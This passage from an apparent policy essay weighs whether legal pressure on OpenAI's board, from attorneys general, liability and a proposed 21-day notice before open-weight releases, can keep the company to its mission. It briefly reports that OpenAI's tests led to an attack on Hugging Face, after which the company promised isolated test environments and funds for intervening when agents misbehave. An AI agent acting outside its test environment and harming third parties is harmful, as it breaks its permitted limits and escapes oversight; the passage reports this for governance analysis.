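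OpenAI's record is mixed evidence that legal pressure can hold a board to its mission. The company dropped its plan to end nonprofit control in May 2025 after talking to the attorneys general, before either had sued. But in July 2026, when the restructuring agreements and California's safety law were both in force, its staff resumed the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Directors may not have known about the earlier warnings, and fear of liability can't change a decision that never reaches them. After the attack, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments and more money for intervening when agents misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). By then it also faced public anger and a damaged reputation, so the legal threat may not have been the main reason.

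No AI company's board is publicly known to have delayed a release because it feared a lawsuit, but such cases would be hard to spot because lawyers give such advice in private. Too much fear of lawsuits could also do harm, by keeping useful models from people who need them or by discouraging directors from asking questions whose answers might later appear in court.

The attorneys general could make outside enforcement more useful for open weights by asking OpenAI to add open-weight releases of its most capable models to the list of actions that require 21 days' notice. OpenAI would still make the decision, but the attorneys general would have time to consult experts and, if necessary, ask a judge for an emergency order before anyone could download the weights.
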